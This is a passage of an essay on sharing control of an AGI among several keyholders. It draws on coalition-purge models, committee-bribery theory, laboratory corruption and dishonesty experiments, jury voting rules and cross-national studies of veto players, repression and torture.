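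In the model, the players without a veto also keep their votes after they have lost everything else. If one faction used an AGI to cancel elections, the other players would lose their votes along with their wealth. The model also requires units that can be divided and transferred, which fits money or computing time better than freedom from arrest.

Players in this model respond only to the current division. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) lets them reward and punish past behaviour. It finds that veto players who need at least one more vote would take all of the dollar being divided if nobody remembered past behaviour, but that patient players can sustain divisions in which those without vetoes keep something. This protection fails if a veto player can make and receive secret side payments. It also requires that the veto players cannot act alone, so it offers nothing to outsiders under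 a pure key rule.

Keyholders themselves are safe only while each of them has a veto, and none of them has one under a rule such as five of nine. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that under any such rule, an agenda setter with enough rounds of proposals gets close to his or her favourite outcome from any starting point. When the players are dividing something, it takes no more rounds than there are players, because in each round the agenda setter can take what at least one more voter has. With nine keyholders and one round per monthly meeting, the agenda setter could do this in nine months.

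### Expelling a member

A keyholder may lose the key. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, count palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's supporting coalition among the internal threats to nondemocratic regimes. In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), they and Daron Acemoglu studied when such a coalition turns on its own members.

In their model, each member of a ruling group has a certain amount of power, such as troops or money. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can expel the rest, who lose everything and never return. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so everybody would like fewer partners. Nobody can make a binding promise, including a promise not to carry out a second purge after the first.

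In a group of two, the stronger member expels the weaker unless they are exactly equal. This is why a group of three can last. If Ana has a power of 3, Ben 4 and Chloe 5, any two of them have more than half of the total of 12 and could expel the third. But the stronger of the remaining two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker has a reason not to join in.

| Plotters | Their combined power | What would happen next |
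|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, against Chloe | 7 | Ben expels Ana |
| Ana and Chloe, against Ben | 8 | Chloe expels Ana |
| Ben and Chloe, against Ana | 9 | Chloe expels Ben |

If two keyholders plotted to remove the third, the senior partner would then remove the junior one. Ana would be the junior partner in a plot with either Ben or Chloe, so she refuses both, and Ben refuses to plot with Chloe for the same reason. No plot forms, and all three remain keyholders.

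If Dan joins them with a power of 10, he is by far the strongest, but he has less than half of the new total of 22. Ana, Ben and Chloe have 12 between them and know their alliance will hold afterwards, so they expel him. Dan can't save himself by offering one or two of them an alliance, because he is so strong that he would have more than half the power in it and could expel his partners.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin show that if members have nearly equal power and a majority can expel the rest, the only stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the last plus one. A council of nine near-equals would expel two members. The remaining seven would then be safe, because any majority that expelled the others would be a group of four, five or six, which would not be stable.

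A stricter rule for expulsion can backfire here as well. Suppose that expelling someone takes more than 58% of the group's power. Ana and Ben have 7 of the original 12, or 58.3%, so they can still remove Chloe. But Ben would then have only 57.1% of what remains, too little to remove Ana. Because the higher threshold protects Ana from Ben afterwards, she joins him in removing Chloe.

Formal votes make this worse, because each keyholder usually has exactly one vote. If two votes out of three can cancel a key, Ana and Ben can cancel Chloe's. Neither can then cancel the other's, because one vote out of two is not a majority, so neither has to fear being next. A rule that all three must approve every use of the AGI therefore gives Chloe little protection if the other two can cancel her key.

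In 2009 the three economists returned to ruling groups in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* By the reasoning above, shared rule can last as long as no member has more power than all the others combined and every subgroup strong enough to carry out a purge would be unsafe for at least one member it needed. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether real juntas behave this way.

### What happens when one member controls the AGI

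Ana, Ben and Chloe hold together because each of them would need an ally to expel anyone. If Chloe's power rises from 5 to 6, the group is still stable. If it rises to 8, she has more power than Ana and Ben combined and can expel both. The change comes suddenly, somewhere past 7, and a modest private advantage from an AGI might be enough to cause it, even without an overwhelming weapon.

Until now, even if Chloe had won, she would have had to build another coalition straight away. Loyal AI would remove that need, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues. Rulers have also often had to accept less competent subordinates in order to get loyal ones. Egorov and Sonin try to explain, among other common patterns, why rulers appoint loyalists to jobs that require competence. A ruler with an AGI that was both obedient and competent would no longer have to choose between the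 two qualities.

A working key system would keep the AGI out of this contest. If the AGI does nothing without all three signatures, no keyholder can add its power to their own, and Chloe stays at 5. Fear of one another then continues to restrain them. But if Chloe could get the AGI to act just once without the others, she might never need their signatures again. Protection against single-leader abuse therefore depends on the key system stopping even the first attempt to bypass it.

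It protects outsiders much less. They have no power in the model and appear only as part of the spoils. A group that has stopped removing its own members can still divide up everything the outsiders own.

### The price of an approval

Somebody might pay reluctant keyholders instead of removing them. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that bribing a committee can cost almost nothing, though it seems natural that it should cost more than bribing one person.

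In his example, three neighbours own a green space that a developer wants to buy for housing at a very low price. All three would hate this, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if his vote is decisive. Each neighbour reasons that if the other two vote the same way, his own vote makes no difference and he may as well take the penny. If they split, his vote decides the matter and the developer will compensate him. So all three vote yes, which means no single vote was decisive, and the developer gets the land after paying only three pennies for the votes.

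Talking to each other doesn't help the committee members unless they can make binding agreements. The trick works for a committee of any size and any threshold short of unanimity. It fails under unanimity because each yes vote is decisive, so the buyer has to compensate everyone in full.

Dal Bó (2007) calls the buyer's ability to pay decisive votes differently key, but a buyer may lack it. If the buyer can reward only a yes vote or only the final result, the price under a two-of-three rule rises to full compensation for two members. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, consider committee members whose losses are private, so the buyer knows only the range. When each loss is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, bribing two of three members costs 2, because both must receive the maximum. Bribing all three costs only about 0.89,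 because each member is less likely to be decisive and settles for less.

| What the buyer can do | Price under 2 of 3 | Price under 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay extra for decisive votes, each loss being 1 | Almost 0 | 3 |
| Pay only for a yes vote or for the result, each loss being 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pay for yes votes, losses being private and between 0 and 1 | About 0.89 | 3 |

These results favour unanimity, and Louis-Sidois and Musolff say that it uniquely protects a committee from outside influence. Under unanimity, the price of buying the committee's approval rises in proportion to the number of members, but it may still be far too low to protect an AGI. Suppose nine keyholders would each approve an abusive use for a billion dollars, and the use is worth a trillion to the buyer. Paying all of them would take nine billion, less than 1% of the gain. Paying ninety-nine keyholders would still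 take less than 10%. Adding keyholders would help mainly by making it more likely that one of them would refuse at any price.

Dal Bó also judges outcomes by adding up the gains and losses of the buyer and the committee. By that standard the trillion-dollar deal is efficient, since the keyholders are fully compensated, but the sum leaves out the people under surveillance. One of his remedies, letting committee members make binding contracts with one another, also leaves out outsiders. The members could then charge the buyer as much as the buyer's entire gain. For AGI keyholders, this would mean a larger share of the proceeds of joint abuse.

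Keyholders' circumstances affect what deals they would accept. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, argue that where institutions are weak, checks on politicians can make them cheaper to buy, because a president who can take little from office has more use for a bribe. They suggest this is one reason why 72% of those voting in Venezuela's 1999 plebiscite, and majorities in Ecuador and Bolivia a decade later, approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents. The evidence for this motive is thin. There was much talk of breaking an oligarchy's hold, but the presidents' speeches did not explicitly mention the idea that checks made them cheaper to buy. Still, a designer who gave keyholders modest salaries and no benefit from the AGI might want to consider who else could offer them a benefit.

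### Would a buyer of AGI approvals have these advantages?

In Dal Bó's basic model, the buyer can see how each person voted. A cryptographic log of signatures would provide this information automatically. If the system revealed only whether enough keys had been used, the cheapest bribes would be impossible under a two-of-three rule. Under unanimity, such a system would hide nothing, because every approval of the AGI's use proves that everyone signed.

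Secrecy can also make bribery cheaper, because constituents can only punish votes they can see. Dal Bó adds a personal penalty for voting yes, such as a bad conscience or the anger of constituents. If this penalty is half as large as the loss from the decision itself, the price of bribing a two-of-three committee rises from almost nothing to one and a half times that loss. So public signatures would work better for keyholders who fear dismissal or prosecution, and secret ones for keyholders who answer to nobody and care only about the result.

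For groups that find unanimity too slow for daily use, he proposes a secret vote, held after members have heard the offers, on whether to switch to unanimity. If the switch needs unanimous support, the buyer can block it by compensating one member. If any one member can force the switch, the buyer can profit only if the gain exceeds everyone's losses. An AGI council could decide by majority but let any member insist on unanimity for a particular decision. That right would amount to a veto, and would share a veto's faults when the status quo is already bad.

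The basic model has one buyer, but there might well be a second, such as a rival state or an organised opposition, who wants the keyholders to refuse. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, show that when two buyers move in turn and the losing one always gets a last chance, buying more votes than the rule requires can be cheaper than buying just enough, because the spare votes make the coalition harder to break. Under unanimity there are no spare votes to buy, and the opponent has to win over only one keyholder. If the opponent would spend $20 billion to stop the plan, the first buyer has to pay each of the nine keyholders $21 billion to make them too expensive to turn. That is $189 billion in total, instead of $9 billion without a second buyer. Unanimity thus gives a lot of leverage to anybody with money who opposes a use of the AGI, whether or not they have the public's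 interests at heart, but no direct benefit to outsiders without money.

Finally, the voters have to believe that the buyer will pay. Dal Bó assumes that buyers keep their promises, and suggests that a large company may do so to protect its reputation because it deals with one legislature after another. A keyholder who asked colleagues to approve a personal takeover would have no such reason to pay them afterwards, because an unchallenged ruler can ignore old debts. Ben and Chloe should therefore refuse Ana's offer, however large, if her plan would leave her in sole control.

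The other keyholders have much better reason to trust a keyholder who proposes that they exploit outsiders together if the AGI will still need all three keys, because anyone who was cheated could refuse the next approval. A permission that expires every month protects each keyholder from being double-crossed, which also makes a corrupt bargain among them easier to keep.

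## Laboratory experiments on shared approval

No court will enforce a corrupt bargain between keyholders, so in the bargaining models each keyholder keeps a promise only when doing so is in their interest. But some people honour deals they could safely break, and some who hold a veto give way when a colleague presses them. Economists and psychologists have studied this behaviour in the laboratory, usually by having two or three students make a decision together, with a chance to earn a few euros by cheating.

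### Two officials and a bribe

Many companies and public offices follow the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a piece of business. In terms of keys, this is a 2-of-2 rule. Anti-corruption bodies widely recommend it, but Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no existing theory or data to support the advice. She therefore tested the principle on 192 participants at the University of Munich.

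In the basic game, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could turn the money down, or accept it and then choose whether to deliver a favour in return. The favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the public, or €1.20 at five cents a unit. In most sessions "the public" was four other people in the room, but in two of the eight the loss came out of a donation to Doctors without Borders. The instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery.

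The same players stayed together for ten rounds, and officials who decided alone completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. This would not happen if officials cared only about money, because an official would then take the bribe in the last round and do nothing. The briber would foresee this and send nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Other sessions had two officials who decided jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they disagreed after that, the answer was no, so each official had a veto. Pairs said yes 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. Two people who each said yes a quarter of the time, independently of each other, would both have said yes about 6% of the time.

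For anyone designing a key system, the most worrying result is that when the two officials initially disagreed about delivering the favour, the deal still went through in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Their messages may explain why. Of the 132 statements Schikora sorted, only 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% were about strategy, mostly that delivering now would bring more money later. When someone did raise the public's interest, a colleague usually went on to argue for the profitable course in the same chat, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs also turned down small bribes somewhat more often than individuals did and rewarded large ones much more reliably, which taught the briber to pay more.

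Most participants also lost money as outsiders to deals in other groups. After Schikora subtracted those losses, participants earned an average of about €13 when officials decided alone, but only €7 to €9 when they decided in pairs. The sample was small, with 28 pairs of officials, but the difference in corruption is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Why other four-eyes experiments disagree

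Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering or taking bribes. The one exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. But Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that a four-eyes rule made no difference in a single round and led to fewer bribes in repeated play.

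Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the rule reduced corruption by adding uncertainty. A briber who does not know an official's price may offer too little, and adding a second official makes this more likely. If a given sum has an even chance of satisfying one official, it has a one-in-four chance of satisfying two officials whose prices are unrelated. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters added intermediaries who knew the lowest bribe an official would take.

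The experiments disagree partly because they required different people to agree. Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, points out that Schikora doubled the officials, while Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch doubled the bribers. A briber pays first and may get nothing back, so a doubtful partner can save the pair money by holding out. Officials who have accepted a bribe already have the money, but they need to deliver the favour to get the next one, so caution loses them income. This is only an interpretation, but it would explain why, in repeated play, a second official raised corruption and a second briber lowered it.

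| Experiment | Who decided jointly | Effect on corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Schikora | Two officials, over ten rounds, with a chat if they disagreed | Rose from 25% to 42–47% |
| Bühren and colleagues | Groups of three, as bribers and as officials | Rose, except among German women |
| Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch | Two bribers | No change in one round, fewer bribes when repeated |
| Fan and colleagues | Officials whose price the briber did not know | Fell, unless an intermediary knew the price |

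Talking may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Tønnesen, Elbæk and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Increases Collaborative Corruption*, found in two experiments that even innocuous everyday conversation could make partners more dishonest. Krasteva (2025), in *What Do You Recommend?*, argues that when team members talk, the honest ones are more likely to adjust to the dishonest ones than the reverse, roughly as Schikora's reluctant officials did. But Horten (2018), in a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared pairs of bribe-takers with and without communication and found no significant effect.

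AGI keyholders would probably be in much the same position as Schikora's officials. Someone with a plan would come to them for approval, and they would know one another and meet repeatedly. The uncertainty that helped in the experiment by Fan and colleagues would protect them against a stranger offering money, but much less against a colleague on the same council or an AI adviser with years of records on how each of them voted.

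Verbel's own experiment tested whether needing a partner makes wrongdoing easier when the payoffs are the same. Three people start with 100 units each. If the corrupt act goes ahead, the official and a citizen end up with 120 each and the third person with 60. In one version, the official embezzles the money. In the other, the citizen must first offer a bribe, which the official can accept or refuse. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to accept the bribe than to embezzle. They had the final say in both versions, so they couldn't tell themselves that someone else had decided. Verbel thinks sharing responsibility made the act feel like less of a burden. Most people asked to judge the acts rated both very inappropriate, and the difference between the ratings was not significant.

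### Lying as a pair

Two people can also cheat together without discussing it. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had one student roll a die in private and type in a number. A second student saw the number, rolled another die in private, and typed in a number too. Each student earned that many euros if the numbers matched and nothing if they didn't. They played 20 rounds, one of which counted for payment, so the most either could win in this part was €6.

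Honest pairs would match in one round out of six, or 16.7%. The 20 pairs, undergraduates in Jena, Germany, reported matches in 81.5% of rounds. Students who rolled both dice themselves reported matches in 55% of rounds. The second player could usually have stopped the fraud by telling the truth, but half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds. Five of the first players reported a six in every round, and their partners reported a matching six each time.

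The partners seem to have lied partly for each other's benefit. When the second player earned a flat €1 whatever happened, the match rate fell to about 41%. It fell by about as much when the first player had the flat €1 instead, even though the second player still had as much to gain. This is an argument for paying keyholders a fixed salary, but 41% is still more than twice the rate expected from honest reports. Weisel and Shalvi later repeated the main experiment in Nottingham with similar results, and doubling the payoffs made no difference.

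Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) found weaker effects in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, which combined 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. In the versions of the die game where both players earned the same, second players reported a match in 52% of rounds on average. That is far above the honest rate but slightly below what Weisel and Shalvi found for students working alone, though in a different sample. Groups of three lied about as much as pairs, and unequal payoffs had no significant effect, which casts doubt on the idea that giving keyholders different stakes would keep them honest. Dishonesty also seemed to spread. When the first player always reported a six, 68% of second players reported a match every time, compared with 26% otherwise.

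The most relevant result for outsiders is that, overall, groups lied less when lying harmed someone other than the experimenter. But when Leib and colleagues split the experiments by type, the reduction was significant only where members reported simultaneously. There was no reduction where the group made one joint decision or where members acted in turn. Keyholders would presumably act in one of these last two ways, either deciding together in a meeting or signing one after another.

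Researchers have tried several times to repeat the die game, which is useful in a field where journals have retracted prominent papers over suspect data. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, had pairs play it face to face and again found more dishonesty than among individuals. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), in *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, found a similar pattern but a smaller effect. They stressed the importance of context and attributed the smaller effect partly to their participants' background in psychology, whereas the original participants had studied economics.

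The latest attempt, *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026), found almost no cheating in the ordinary game. The 144 participants, mostly Hungarian students, each played second to a computer program that they believed was a person. The median player reported three matches in 20 rounds, about what honesty would produce, and players did not cheat more when their partner kept reporting high numbers. But when a win also sent 300 forints (about 75 cents) to a charity of the player's choice, the median rose to four matches with an honest partner and five with a dishonest one. These differences are small, but they suggest that scrupulous keyholders might be more likely to approve a surveillance programme if its sponsor presented it as protecting children than if he offered them money.

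### Voting against one's own evidence

In all these experiments, the participants knew what the honest choice was. Keyholders often won't know whether a proposed use of the AGI is abusive, because each may have seen only part of the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that doubters may then have a reason to approve a plan even under a unanimity rule, which looks safest because a single doubter can stop the plan.

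Their argument was about juries, but it also applies to three keyholders who all want to pass sound proposals and stop harmful ones. In this example, half of all proposals are harmful, and each keyholder has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Ana's evidence suggests that a proposal is harmful. If Ben or Chloe refuses, the proposal fails however she votes. Her vote matters only if they both approve, and if they are voting on their evidence, both of them must have seen something favourable. One favourable piece cancels out Ana's unfavourable one, and the other makes the proposal 70% likely to be sound, so she should approve it.

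But keyholders with unfavourable evidence can't all approve every time, because an approval would then reveal nothing and Ana would have no reason to trust it. In equilibrium, each of them approves just often enough to make the others indifferent between approving and refusing. With three keyholders, that is 31% of the time. The table uses Feddersen and Pesendorfer's formula for unanimity and assumes that keyholders consider a wrong approval and a wrong refusal equally bad.

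| Keyholders | Approve despite contrary evidence | Harmful proposals passed if all follow their own evidence | Harmful proposals passed if all vote strategically | Harmful proposals passed by a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 2.7% | 14% | 22% |
| 6 | 65% | Below 0.1% | 19% | 7% |
| 9 | 77% | Below 0.01% | 20% | 10% |

The bare majorities are two of three, four of six and five of nine, and under those rules keyholders have no reason to vote against their evidence. With nine keyholders, unanimity lets through twice as many harmful proposals as a majority of five. Adding more keyholders slightly raises the share of harmful proposals that pass under unanimity, towards 23%. Unanimity also blocks about half of the sound proposals.

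The effect depends heavily on how cautious the keyholders are. If they wanted to be 90% sure before approving a proposal, three keyholders would each follow their own evidence, and nine would let through only about 0.5% of harmful proposals. Telling keyholders that a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal could therefore do more good than changing the threshold, but it would also block more sound proposals.

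Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with jars of coloured balls. Seven balls in ten were red in one jar and blue in the other. Each student drew one ball from the group's jar without showing it to anyone, and the group then voted on which jar it had. A correct decision earned each member 50 cents and a wrong one 5 cents. When the group needed a unanimous vote to choose one of the jars, students whose ball suggested the other jar still voted for the one requiring unanimity 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%.

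People do vote against their evidence, apparently because they work out, or at least sense, when their vote will count. But under unanimity, the larger groups made fewer of the errors that correspond to convicting an innocent person, although the theory predicted they would make more. Some students voted no even when their evidence was favourable, and in a group of six, one stubborn or careless person is enough to block a decision. These no votes made unanimity safer than the theory implies, but they would also block good proposals.

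The problem shrinks if people can share what they know. When Guarnaschelli and colleagues let students hold a non-binding straw poll first, most of them revealed their evidence honestly and then voted on the combined result. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, allowed free discussion and found that groups made better decisions, and that it then mattered much less whether the rule was a simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity. It may seem odd that talking helped here when it did so much damage in Schikora's experiment. But here the students mostly did better by getting the answer right, whereas Schikora's officials could do better at the public's expense, and talking helped them do that. (Pooling evidence also assumes that the keyholders have separate evidence to pool, which they would not if they all relied on the same briefing.)

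Another remedy is to separate voting no from vetoing. Under unanimity, a keyholder who votes no both reports a doubt and blocks the proposal, so people who only want to report a doubt may keep quiet. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018), Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe proposed giving everyone three options: yes, no and veto. A proposal passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes and nobody vetoes it. Someone with mildly unfavourable evidence can then vote no and leave the decision to the majority, while someone whose basic interests are at risk can still block the proposal. The paper proved that voters do at least as well under this rule as under unanimity, and in the experiments reported in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2017), by the same three economists, they did better.

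This rule is attractive when keyholders are honest but unsure of the facts, though it might be dangerous if they are sure of the facts but timid. If four of nine keyholders thought a surveillance plan was wrong but none wanted to be the person who vetoed it, they could all vote no and the plan would still pass by five votes to four. Under unanimity, any one of those votes would have stopped it. The proof of the rule's superiority is also based only on the interests of the people voting.

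### Students, small sums and assigned preferences

Most of these participants were students, and the sums were small. Weisel and Shalvi found that doubling the stakes made no difference, but even the doubled stakes were only £12. Leib and colleagues found that in games where members acted in turn, lying, measured as a share of the largest possible gain, was 1.3 percentage points higher for each additional dollar a group could earn. No experiment in their collection offered a group more than about $50. That range is too narrow to predict what people would do with a country's treasury at stake, but the trend gives some reason to worry that larger stakes would increase lying.

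The laboratory setting may also exaggerate dishonesty. Groups in the laboratory took 46.5% of the most they could have gained by lying, compared with 12.7% in field experiments. People who sign up for paid experiments may care more about money than most, and perhaps they don't think lying to a researcher about a die roll is really wrong. But keyholders wouldn't be a random sample of the public either, since they would have sought high office or been chosen by someone who held it.

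Nobody in these experiments risked a career or a prison sentence, and Leib and colleagues excluded studies in which lying was punished. A real keyholder who approved an abuse might face prosecution if the government later changed, which would make them more careful than a student, but one who refused a president might be fired or arrested. Schikora's reluctant officials risked only a smaller payment by refusing, and most of them still gave in.

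The experimenters also set the participants' financial incentives. Schikora gave both officials the same payoffs, so they shared a financial ideal point, and the second veto was a case of absorption. The officials' only reason to refuse was conscience. The experiment is therefore a fair test of adding a keyholder who would profit from joint abuse, but a poor test of adding one with different interests, such as a judge or a member of the opposition. In the bribery and die-rolling games, the second person never had to approve something that would leave him worse off than refusing, so these games provide almost no evidence about single-leader abuse.

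## Cross-national statistics on veto players, repression and the rule of law

The veto players in a real government often want different things, and their decisions can put people in prison, whereas Schikora's officials had identical financial interests and were playing for a few euros. Since the 1990s, political scientists have compared governments with few and many veto players, mostly by regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. They can't add a veto player to a country and keep everything else the same, so their results are correlations, and some conflict.

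### Do vetoes slow change?

Vetoes are unlikely to prevent abuse if they rarely prevent government action of any kind. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested whether they prevent legislation, using 75 significant laws on working time and working conditions. Fifteen Western European countries passed these laws between 1981 and 1991, about five per country. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer of them.

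The sample is small, and the result is less general than it looks. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) point out in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that when Tsebelis separated the governments by type, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their parliamentary majority if any one party left.

Angelova and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, filled gaps from OECD surveys, and listed about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 Western European countries from about 1985 to 2005. The average was roughly 18 reforms per country per year. They placed each governing party on a left–right scale using its election manifesto, and measured the distance between the two parties furthest apart.

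| Type of government | Change in yearly reforms for each extra point of distance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 fewer | 1.4 fewer to 0.7 more |
| Minimal winning cabinets | 1.7 fewer | 2.7 fewer to 0.8 fewer |
| Minority and oversized cabinets | 0.5 more | 0.7 fewer to 1.7 more |

Across all governments, distance made no detectable difference to the number of reforms. In minimal winning cabinets, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year to 14 as distance rose from its lowest to its highest value in the data.

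Distance slowed change only in minimal winning cabinets. Subgroup results can easily be flukes, but this one is more credible because the same subgroup stood out in the earlier study and there is a good reason why it should. Every party in a minimal winning cabinet is a genuine veto player, since the cabinet needs the votes of all its parties and no others. An oversized coalition has at least one party to spare, which is like a keyholder under a 2-of-3 rule. A minority government needs votes from parties outside the cabinet, whose positions the measure left out.

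Neither study shows that the number of veto players matters in its own right. On a single left–right line, a party between two others will accept any change that both of them accept, so in the theory the number of parties makes no difference once the distance between the outermost ones is known. Kreppel, whose work Angelova and colleagues review, found that Italian governments between the 1950s and the 1990s passed fewer laws when they contained more parties, but did not measure ideological distance. Adding a party can widen a coalition's ideological range but never narrow it, so a count of parties will partly reflect the effect of distance.

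Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, shows how far counting veto players can diverge from measuring the distance between them. He imagines a government with five veto players who want to spend 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35% of national income on social policy. The count is five, but the range is only four percentage points, and the middle three players don't affect it. A government with two players who want 25% and 40% would have a count of two but a range of 15 points. The first government is therefore more constrained than the second when measured by count, but less constrained when measured by distance.

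The evidence that the distance between veto players matters is better than the evidence that their number does, but it is mixed. Angelova and colleagues report that Tsebelis and Chang studied 19 OECD countries from 1973 to 1990 and found that budgets changed less where veto players were further apart. But Boockmann found no support for the theory in data on the ratification of 52 international labour conventions by 17 industrialised democracies, and a study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect.

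Governments also introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. Keyholders may likewise approve much more in an emergency than in an ordinary year, even if nobody changes the rules.

The main weakness of all this work for anyone worried about abuse is that it counts reforms regardless of whom they help. In Angelova and colleagues' data, a new subsidy for hiring older workers and a cut in those workers' job protection each count as one reform. A country that passes fewer laws may be avoiding bad ones or failing to repeal them. Jahn quotes Tsebelis's remark that having many veto players could be good or bad for economic growth, since they lock in whatever policies a country inherited.

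### Corruption and property

James Madison hoped that dividing power would restrain those who held it. A modern version of this idea is that veto players find it harder to collude in taking bribes as their number rises. Politicians who can't sell their votes lose little from stronger courts and police, so they become more willing to vote for laws that strengthen them. In 2004, political scientists tested this prediction on 35 emerging democracies and found that those with several veto players had a stronger rule of law.

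This is probably the most encouraging statistical result for a key system, because it concerns abuse directly. It is also the opposite of the result in Schikora's experiment, perhaps because a rival party can often win votes by exposing a bribe, unlike a second official with the same payoffs as the first.

The result has weaknesses beyond the small number of countries. Ratings of the rule of law usually rest on the judgement of experts or business people, who may score a country higher partly because they see many checks in its constitution. Causation could also run the other way, if countries where the powerful already respect the law are better at keeping several veto players in place.

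Justesen (2015), in *Making and Breaking Property Rights*, used panel data, which follow the same countries over several years, to study why some governments protect property and others don't. He distinguished institutions that make a government accountable to large groups in society from institutions that divide power among veto players. Accountability to large groups was associated with better protection of property, but he found no particular effect from veto players. They may still have a modest effect, which can be hard to detect in noisy data.

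Accountability to voters may reconcile the two findings. All 35 emerging democracies held elections, so their additional veto players worked alongside voters who could punish the whole government. If that accountability provides most of the protection, veto players might help when they add to it but do little when they replace it. Keyholders chosen by a president or a company board would be a substitute for accountability to voters.

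Who the veto players are also matters in an argument about Latin America that a researcher tested on 20 countries between 1996 and 2012. According to the argument, a government's promises become more credible when opposition politicians hold some of the vetoes, because the government then has more to lose by changing course. An extra veto held by the president's own party would add much less credibility. In the spatial model, this is the difference between a newcomer at 15 and one at 55.

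### Ending torture

Research on repression often distinguishes "voice" (the public's ability to choose and remove leaders in elections) from "veto" (the ability of other officials to block those leaders). Christian Davenport compared the two in *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), using data from 137 countries between 1976 and 1996. He found that voice generally reduced repression more than veto did. The two effects are hard to separate because countries with competitive elections usually have strong legislatures and courts too. But the finding fits Justesen's result for property, and it counts against a scheme that gives a few keyholders vetoes and gives the public no vote.

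Both kinds of check may fail when a government is under attack. In *The Puzzle of Abu Ghraib*, for which they assembled data from 146 countries, Davenport, Moore and Armstrong argued that when a state faced violent dissent, voice would do little to prevent torture, and vetoes and freedom of expression would lose much of their force. This is plausible, since a legislator who would normally object to torture may be as frightened of a bombing campaign as the president is.

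These studies concern how much repression a state uses, but torture can also be very hard to end. Conrad and Moore (2010) found in *What Stops the Torture?* that a state whose agents tortured people one year had a 93% chance of doing so the next. If that rate held, almost half of such states would torture people every year for the following decade.

States that used torture rarely stopped while they faced violent dissent. Once the violence ended, states with popular suffrage and a free press were considerably more likely to stop. But the more veto points a government had, the less likely it was to stop.

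A likely explanation is that an interrogator can begin torturing prisoners without asking a legislature, and his superiors can let it continue by doing nothing, but ending it usually takes a deliberate decision to inspect prisons, prosecute offenders or retrain guards. Conrad and Moore treat this as a problem of supervision, in which leaders must want to create institutions that discourage jailers from using torture. Each veto point gives someone content with the status quo another chance to block those institutions.

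The finding deserves some caution because researchers learn about torture mainly from reports by governments and human-rights organisations, and a country with many independent institutions may be easier to investigate. Its torture would then be more likely to appear in the record year after year, while a closed state could seem to have stopped torturing people when it had not. The measure also counts veto points without showing whether the people holding them disagreed.

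Unlike abuse in a prison, abuse of an AGI under a working key system could not begin until the keyholders had approved something. But a programme they had approved to find terrorists might expand to include journalists without another vote, and a single keyholder could then veto any attempt to reverse the expansion.

### Slower to start and slower to stop

By this account, vetoes should delay the end of abuse as well as its beginning. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the predominant view as a more general trade-off, in which governments with more veto players are better at keeping commitments but worse at adapting. This resistance to change can also protect good policies. One model of economic reform predicts that governments with several veto players are less likely to reverse their reforms, and evidence from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union supports it.

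A simple calculation shows how much the effect of extra vetoes depends on whether a government is already abusing its people. Suppose a government that isn't abusive has a 2% chance of becoming so in any year (an invented figure), and an abusive one has a 7% chance of stopping (Conrad and Moore's figure for torture). Suppose also that extra vetoes halve both chances.

| Effect of the extra vetoes | Chance of starting each year | Chance of stopping each year | Abusive after ten years, if not at first | Abusive after ten years, if abusive at first | Abusive in the long run |
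|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra vetoes | 2% | 7% | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| Both chances halved | 1% | 3.5% | 8% | 71% | 22% |
| Only the chance of starting halved | 1% | 7% | 7% | 51% | 12.5% |

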